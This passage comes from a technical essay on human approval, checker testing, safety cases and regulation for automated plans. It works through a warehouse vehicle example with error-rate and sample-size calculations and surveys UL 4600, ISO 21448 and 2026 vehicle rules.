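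A study of breast cancer treatment plans partly supports each side. Of the automated plans, 74% met every clinical goal, and small manual adjustments that fixed known failures raised the share to 86%. But planners also adjusted 35% of the plans that already met every goal. Those edits may have improved the plans, changed them to suit someone's taste or, as in the alarm task, damaged them. Requiring every edited plan to pass the checker again reduces that risk and lets people keep practising.

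Both debaters want clinicians to give final approval, but they disagree about the work before it. Human approval is worth keeping where the person has information or values that the checker lacks, and enough time to apply them. Where neither is true, approval mainly shifts the blame to an operator who couldn't have seen the fault, and gives the engineers less reason to fix the check.

### What the approval screen should show

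For the crossing on a wet floor, a useful screen would contain the following:

| Element | Content for this crossing |
|---|---|
| Proposed plan | Cross at 1.25 m/s in 9.6 s, with the route drawn on a map |
| Tightest criterion | Separation: 6.42 m required, 7 m measured, possibly only 6.5 m |
| Inputs that differ from the default | Braking 0.5 m/s² instead of 1 m/s², because the floor sensor reports water |
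| Separate evidence | A current camera image of the floor and the aisle |
| Not checked | Whether the load is secure |
| Nearest alternative | 2 m/s: refused, because it needs 11.48 m |
| Choices | Approve, slow down, wait or refuse |
| If nobody answers | The vehicle stays at the edge of the aisle |

The screen should show the inputs prominently because the planted margin errors were invisible in the results. It should show only inputs that differ from the default or strongly affect the verdict, since some users in the study by He and colleagues complained that the plans were already too detailed. The supervisor can see from the label "not checked" where she needs to use her own judgement. Without it, she could take a row of green ticks to mean that the software has checked everything.

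The layout should also make refusal as easy as approval. If refusing requires a written reason and approving takes one click, tired people will approve. A short checklist can also help. *Development and validation of a checklist*, on the review of automatically generated treatment plans, notes that earlier studies found better error detection with checklists. The supervisor might have to answer whether the floor looks wet in the image and whether anyone could step out from behind a rack. She has to look at the image to answer either question, but she could tick a box marked "plan reviewed" without looking.

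### Testing reviewers with faulty plans

Engineers can test an approval screen by mixing faulty plans with good ones and recording how reviewers respond. They should take the faults from the list of hazards and include different kinds: a wrong input, a missing person, a harmless-looking step in the wrong place, and a correct plan for the wrong aisle. Some should be faults that the checker would pass, because the human is there to catch these. The software must block every planted faulty plan from running, even if the reviewer approves it.

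How reviewers judge good plans matters as much as how they judge faulty ones. If the engineers had counted only the faults caught, three of the physicists would have had a perfect score for margins, including the one who objected to 18 out of 20 plans. The engineers should record false acceptances and false rejections separately, along with the time spent on each plan and whether an edit made it better or worse. The case of the distracted therapist shows why they should not use reviewers' confidence as a substitute for these measurements.

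Test conditions should resemble an ordinary shift, with its noise, interruptions and usual number of requests. The share of faulty plans is hard to get right. A test in which one plan in four is faulty gives quick results, but reviewers soon expect faults and may search harder than they would if one plan in 500 were faulty. A sensible compromise is a concentrated test before the screen goes into use, followed by occasional planted plans during normal work. Reviewers should know that some plans are planted, but not when they will appear, and should hear promptly about any they missed.

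A reviewer who catches all 20 planted faults could still miss up to about 14% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. Engineers can compare two screens by giving each to a comparable group of reviewers with the same set of plans. If reviewers catch more wrong inputs with the new screen but also reject twice as many good plans, it may be better to have the software compare the inputs and to remove the question about them from the screen.

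## Testing the checker and making the safety case

Engineers can test a checker in much the same way as a human reviewer, by giving it plans with known verdicts and counting both kinds of mistake. Suppose that 1% of the plans the warehouse planner proposes are unacceptable, and that the checker misses 2% of those and wrongly rejects 3% of the rest. For 10,000 proposals, the results are:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
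|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable plans | 2 | 98 | 100 |
| Acceptable plans | 9,603 | 297 | 9,900 |
| All plans | 9,605 | 395 | 10,000 |

The checker lets two unacceptable plans run, and only 98 of its 395 rejections, about a quarter, are justified. Most rejections are mistakes even though the checker judges 97% of acceptable plans correctly, because acceptable plans outnumber unacceptable ones by 99 to 1. The share of justified rejections falls further as the planner improves. If only one plan in 1,000 is unacceptable, the vehicle makes about 30 needless stops for every justified one, and staff may start looking for a way to switch the checker off.

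If the warehouse's 20 vehicles make 600 proposals an hour between them, a rate of two in 10,000 means that a bad plan runs about once in every eight-hour shift. Most of these plans would injure nobody, because an injury also requires a person to be walking towards the vehicle at the wrong moment, but few safety engineers would be happy with that rate.

Engineers also have to say what counts as one check. If the checker runs ten times a second, an 8 s crossing involves 80 checks. If each check had an independent 3% chance of a false rejection, the vehicle would interrupt about 91% of its good crossings. The real share would be lower, because successive checks use almost the same measurements and their errors tend to occur together. A report on a checker should therefore give its error rates per crossing as well as per check.

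### How many bad plans a test needs

If a checker's true miss rate is *p*, the chance that it catches all of *n* independent bad plans is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below *p*, engineers need enough plans to bring this chance down to 5%:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

For a limit of 2%, this gives 149 bad plans, and the checker has to catch every one. A limit of 1% requires 299 and 0.1% requires 2,995, so the number is roughly 3/*p*.

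A checker has to be much better than the limit to pass this test reliably. With a true miss rate of 1%, half of what the engineers allow, it has only a 22% chance of catching all 149. With a true rate of 0.1%, the chance is 86%. Engineers can allow one miss if they use 236 plans, but they have to decide this before the test starts. If they repair the checker after a miss, they need a fresh set of plans, because they have fitted the checker to the old set.

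The calculation assumes that the bad plans are independent and representative, which is harder to achieve than collecting enough of them. Suppose the 149 plans come from only 30 crossings, and the checker gets either all or none of the plans from each crossing right. The test then provides as much evidence as 30 independent plans, and shows only that the miss rate is below about 9.5%. The mix of hazards also matters. If nine of the 149 plans involve somebody hidden by a rack, catching all nine shows only that the miss rate for that hazard is below about 28%.

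Planted faults are convenient, but they include only the faults that somebody thought of. The planner's own bad plans are more representative, and engineers can collect them by running the planner on live sensor data without letting it move a vehicle. At 600 proposals an hour, the planner would produce 14,900 plans in about 25 hours, 149 of them bad. Someone then has to find the bad plans without relying on the checker, because the ones it misses are among the plans it accepts. A slower analysis using data from ceiling cameras could sort most of the plans, and people could judge the doubtful ones.

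The verdicts used in the test must not come from the checker's own formula either. Otherwise the test shows only that the code matches the formula. The program that Zhang and colleagues used to judge household plans caught every dangerous one because its own formula determined which plans counted as dangerous.

A mathematical proof reduces the testing a checker needs but does not eliminate it. For a reachable-set check, engineers can prove that the calculation covers every movement within the stated limits, and can then concentrate their testing on the measurements and the limits. No such proof exists for a language model that scores plans against a rubric, so engineers have to test all of its behaviour and repeat the tests whenever they change the model.

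### When planner and checker fail together

The figure of two in 10,000 comes from multiplying 1% by 2%. This is correct only if the 2% applies to the bad plans this planner produces. It may not, because whatever causes a bad plan can also mislead the checker.

Suppose that 90 of the 100 bad plans in 10,000 are planning errors, such as a speed too high for the distance, and the checker misses 2% of these. The planner produces the other ten because the scanner fails to detect someone in dark clothing. If the checker uses the same scanner, it accepts all ten. The number of bad plans that run rises from 2 to 11.8, and a test made up entirely of planning errors would not reveal it. Engineers could respond in several ways:

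| Arrangement | Planning errors that run | Scanner failures that run | Total per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker, same scanner | 1.8 | 10 | 11.8 |
| Planner with a tenth of the planning errors | 0.18 | 10 | 10.2 |
| Second, independent checker, same scanner | 0.04 | 10 | 10.0 |
| One checker with an added sensor that misses one in ten of these people | 1.8 | 1 | 2.8 |

The added sensor helps far more than a better planner or a second checker, although it does not address planning errors. It also increases false rejections. If the vehicle stops whenever either sensor reports a person, and each sensor wrongly reports one for 3% of good plans, the false rejection rate rises from 3% to almost 6%.

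Shared maps and training data, like a shared scanner, can make the planner and checker fail together. If the warehouse map omits a new side aisle, the planner will drive past it at full speed and the checker will not flag the danger. In the RoboGuard tests, the planner and the guard both used GPT-4o, so a danger that GPT-4o does not recognise could get past both. Using models from two companies would help somewhat, but they may have been trained on much of the same text. Two programs with no shared code can also fail together if both teams assumed a dry floor.

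The best way to find such links is to cause the shared failure on purpose. Engineers can cover part of the scanner, delete an aisle from the map or wet the floor, then see whether the checker still rejects the resulting plans. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) expect developers to look for common causes of failure throughout development and to write safety requirements that deal with them.

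### The argument for the warehouse vehicle

A test result supports only one part of the claim that a vehicle is safe, and a *safety case* connects the parts. Hawkins and colleagues follow the common view that a safety case argues, step by step and from evidence, that a system is safe for a particular purpose in particular surroundings.

The method has eight stages. Developers describe the operating context, identify hazardous scenarios and define a *safe operating concept*, which specifies how the system must behave to keep those scenarios under control. They derive safety requirements from the concept, justify the design and deal with possible failures. They then consider operation outside the intended context and verify the system. For a machine with a plan checker, most of the acceptability criteria belong in the safe operating concept and the requirements.

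Developers break each requirement down as the design becomes more detailed. At each level, they provide evidence that the system meets the requirement, pass it on to the next level, or both. For the 2 m/s crossing, the requirement to keep 6.28 m from a person becomes three requirements: the scanner must detect people at that distance, the software and brake controls must react within 0.3 s, and the brakes must slow the vehicle at 1 m/s². Developers can measure each of these separately.

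The main argument for the warehouse vehicle needs six claims. The last is about runtime monitors, which check during a crossing whether the criteria and the assumptions behind the approval still hold.

| Claim | Evidence | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| The criteria cover the hazards | Hazard analysis, near-miss records, review by warehouse staff | Nobody considered a person crouching behind a trolley |
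| The specifications express the criteria | Formulas translated back into words, test plans with obvious verdicts | The test plans never include a person who arrives halfway through |
| The checker decides correctly | Proof of the calculation, 149 or more bad plans all caught | The bad plans were easier to recognise than real ones |
| Its inputs are good enough | Braking tests on the warehouse floor, detection tests with people | Everyone in the detection tests wore a bright vest |
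| Rejection leads to safety | Fallback tests at every permitted speed, including with the main computer switched off | The vehicle may stop in front of the fire door |
| Monitors cover the assumptions | A list that pairs each assumption with a monitor, tests with deliberate faults | A monitor may notice a broken assumption too late |

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) call such objections *defeaters* in the safety argument templates they wrote at the consultancy Adelard for the British defence laboratory Dstl. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, such as a recording in which the scanner failed to detect a worker 4 m away. An *undercutting* defeater gives a reason to doubt a claim but doesn't show that it is false. The bright vests are an example, since the scanner might detect dark clothing just as well.

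The engineers can answer the objection about the vests by repeating the detection tests with dark clothing. If the scanner fails these tests, they have to add a sensor or require everyone in the aisle to wear a vest, because rewording the claim to make the document look better would protect no one. Requiring vests adds an assumption to the argument, which a monitor or a supervisor then has to check.

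Detecting a broken assumption doesn't always leave enough time to stop. A monitor may immediately recognise that somebody running at 3 m/s exceeds the assumed walking speed of 1.6 m/s. But the runner must be at least 6.975 m away for a vehicle travelling at 1.5 m/s to stop before the runner can reach it, so a monitor that first sees the runner 5 m away cannot guarantee a stop in time. The engineers then have to keep runners out of the aisle, lower the vehicle's speed, or count the danger as part of the remaining risk.

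#### Whether the six claims are enough

Even if all six claims are true, the vehicle could still hurt someone. A technician might move it with a remote control that bypasses the checker, or its battery might catch fire. Bloomfield and colleagues use a *side claim* to state why a set of smaller claims is sufficient for the larger one. Here the side claim would be that the vehicle never moves without an accepted plan and that a separate argument covers dangers unrelated to its motion. Writing this down lets engineers test the first half and reviewers ask to see the separate argument.

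Hawkins and colleagues also divide their top claim into safety inside and outside the intended operating context. The six claims mostly concern safety inside it. A burst pipe can wet the floor and put the vehicle outside that context within a few minutes. The argument has to show that the vehicle recognises the change, makes the transition safely and has a low-risk way to behave afterwards. It also has to cover periods when a person is driving.

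The York method covers only work done before deployment, so the warehouse needs its own procedures for updates and incident reports. The method also focuses on a single autonomous system and its interactions, and doesn't explicitly address the extra problems of several systems working together. For example, two of the warehouse's 20 vehicles could each stop safely but together block an exit.

Confidence in the whole argument is lower than confidence in its parts. If the engineers are 95% confident in each of the six claims and the doubts are unrelated, the chance that all six are true is about 74%. The other 26% is the chance that at least one claim is false, not the chance of an accident, since a false claim may matter only rarely. Bloomfield and colleagues regard calculating confidence as a research topic and expect many assessors to judge the remaining doubts qualitatively.

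The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, which is a good reason to be suspicious of their argument. Bloomfield and colleagues list personal bias among the sources of doubt and suggest building a counter-case that tries to refute the claim. In the warehouse, someone outside the project could spend a week looking for a bad plan that the checker accepts. If they had enough time and access to search seriously and still found none, that would be better evidence than another favourable review.

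### UL 4600 and ISO 21448

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products from the American safety organisation UL, requires the developer to produce a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence. It lists many hazards, design questions and common mistakes, and the developer must address each one or explain why it does not apply. It also requires an independent assessment and safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken during use to check whether the claims still hold. For the warehouse, one indicator could be how often a moving vehicle comes closer to a person than the separation formula allows.

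Bloomfield and colleagues cite the standard as an example of setting high-level objectives and leaving the means to the developer. It does not prescribe a maximum miss rate or a particular kind of checker. This approach suits new technology, for which a fixed test could soon be out of date, but it makes the result depend heavily on the assessor. A developer could meet the formal requirements with a long document and weak evidence if nobody competent reads it.

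ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, such as when a scanner works as designed but cannot detect dark clothing. Engineers must find the weaknesses of the intended function and the conditions that turn them into hazards, including foreseeable misuse. They test known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones, for example through long periods of varied operation. They then compare the remaining risk with the acceptance criteria and keep looking for new hazards after release.

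A test with 149 planted plans covers only part of what ISO 21448 requires, because planted plans represent known hazards. Unknown hazards may appear in the planner's own proposals or in near misses. ISO 21448 is for road vehicles and UL 4600 is mainly for them, but the warehouse engineers can use the methods of both without claiming compliance.

### Whether the remaining risk is acceptable

After all the tests and repairs, some risk remains, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it. For the warehouse, the engineers can begin with an estimate. Twenty vehicles that operate for 4,000 hours a year propose 2.4 million plans. If one in 1,000 bad plans that run causes an injury, the expected numbers are:

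| Case | Bad plans run per 10,000 | Bad plans run per year | Injuries per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 2 | 480 | 0.48 |
| Planner and checker share a scanner | 11.8 | 2,832 | 2.8 |
| Checker has an added sensor | 2.8 | 672 | 0.67 |

Sharing the scanner raises the injury rate from one every two years to almost three a year. Adding the sensor would prevent about two injuries a year. British employers must reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable, and an employer would find it hard to argue that the sensor was too expensive.

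Even if the checker is perfect and every plan that runs meets every criterion, somebody may still run into the aisle or fall in front of a vehicle. If the resulting chance of injury is one in ten million per crossing, the expected number of injuries from 2.4 million crossings a year is 0.24. If the warehouse doubles its fleet and the number of crossings doubles too, the expected number rises to 0.48, although each plan still meets the same criteria. A plan-level criterion cannot show whether the total is acceptable because it doesn't take the number of crossings into account.

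The total also doesn't show who bears the risk. If most of the 0.24 injuries would happen to the few people at one packing station, the average for the whole staff is little help in judging whether the arrangement is fair to them. Hawkins and colleagues do not define "sufficiently safe" in their guidance and assume that an acceptable definition exists. They warn that people may tolerate a different level of risk from an autonomous system than from a conventional machine, so a direct comparison with the old forklift trucks may not be enough to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Assessors also have to weigh new risks against the injuries that automation prevents.

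A numerical target makes the decision explicit, but injury records alone seldom show that a system has met it. The warehouse would have to run for about 150 years without an injury to show with 95% confidence that its injury rate is below one in 50 years. Engineers therefore have to combine estimates from braking tests, checker tests and near misses, each of which depends on its own assumptions.

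The British government gave similar reasons for leaving a numerical target out of its proposed safety standard for self-driving vehicles. According to the Department for Transport's consultation document *Automated vehicles* (2026), early deployments will be too small to produce statistically significant results. Collision rates vary between types of road, local police data are not always reliable, and the results arrive after the decision to authorise a vehicle. The department also cites Waymo's research over 56.7 million miles in the United States, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers. A newcomer would lack the data for a useful comparison like this, and the department cautions that the findings come from a single company.

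### What vehicle regulators require at the end of 2026

In June 2026 a UN forum approved global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the two versions of these rules. The UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, which are expected to include EU members, Japan and South Korea. The other is a non-binding template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada.

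The binding version isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified the contracting parties of the draft on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object. The draft will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

Manufacturers will have to show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They need a safety management system and a safety case, which the authorities review, and evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. The vehicle must avoid collisions, obey traffic law and have a safe fallback, and the manufacturer must keep monitoring it after release. According to Inside Global Tech, the rules do not prescribe fixed test procedures.

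A manufacturer also has some freedom in deciding what a competent and careful driver would do. Proposed guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs allows it to compare its system with either a model of a driver or specified behaviours. The guidance favours neither, but the manufacturer must explain its choice. This flexibility makes sense for systems that work differently, but two manufacturers could use different standards for the same manoeuvre.

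In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a statement of safety principles, which the transport secretary must consider when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The June 2026 draft uses careful and competent human drivers as the standard and contains ten principles. For example, vehicles should obey traffic law, respond to hazards early, adapt to the weather, behave predictably and stay within the limits of their design. In October, the trade association techUK reported in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* that the transport department still had to analyse responses to the draft and that Parliament must approve the final text. The government aims to have the full framework in place in 2027, according to Mondaq's *A Guide For Businesses Considering Self-driving Fleets*.

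The department expects that vehicles that each drive carefully and competently will together be as safe as careful and competent drivers. This is plausible but not guaranteed, for the same reason that individually acceptable crossings can add up to an unacceptable number of injuries. As a safeguard, the Act requires the government to assess the performance of authorised vehicles every year.

The EU has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles. They require authorities to assess whether the manufacturer's safety concept covers the relevant traffic scenarios and hazards, and whether its validation results are good enough (EUR-Lex). The United States had no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving systems in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. In July, its road-safety regulator began collecting comments on topics for new guidance, which may include a chapter on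 the safety case (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The comment period runs until July 2027.

#### Rules for a single plan

A single plan can break some of these requirements. A plan to exceed the speed limit, for example, would violate traffic law. But the UN and British rules mainly determine whether a type of vehicle or driving system may go on the road. The summaries of the UN regulation by Inside Global Tech and the Department for Transport don't mention a duty to have a separate component test each plan before it runs. Summaries can omit details, so a manufacturer would need to confirm this in the regulation itself.

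The older UN Regulation No. 157, for automated lane keeping, comes closer to a criterion for plans because it sets a minimum following distance that depends on speed. A checker could apply that distance to every planned path, but the regulation applies it to the car's behaviour and leaves the manufacturer to decide how the car maintains it.

Single actions may matter more after an incident. The Department for Transport suggests that its principles could help the government judge whether a particular collision or piece of driving met the standard, and decide on sanctions. In its response, techUK asks regulators to judge classes of behaviour proportionately and in context. This would prevent one harmless breach from counting as proof that a vehicle is unsafe, but could make a serious single failure easier to excuse as an exception.

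European drone law goes further than these vehicle rules by requiring operators in U-space to get approval for each flight plan. A car replaces its plan many times a second, so no authority could approve each one. A manufacturer can instead use its checker as evidence in the safety case, with the measured error rates and an argument about shared failures. The UN regulation covers passenger and goods vehicles and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), so it does not apply to the warehouse vehicle. That vehicle's builder has to look to workplace and machinery law and to standards such as ISO 3691-4.
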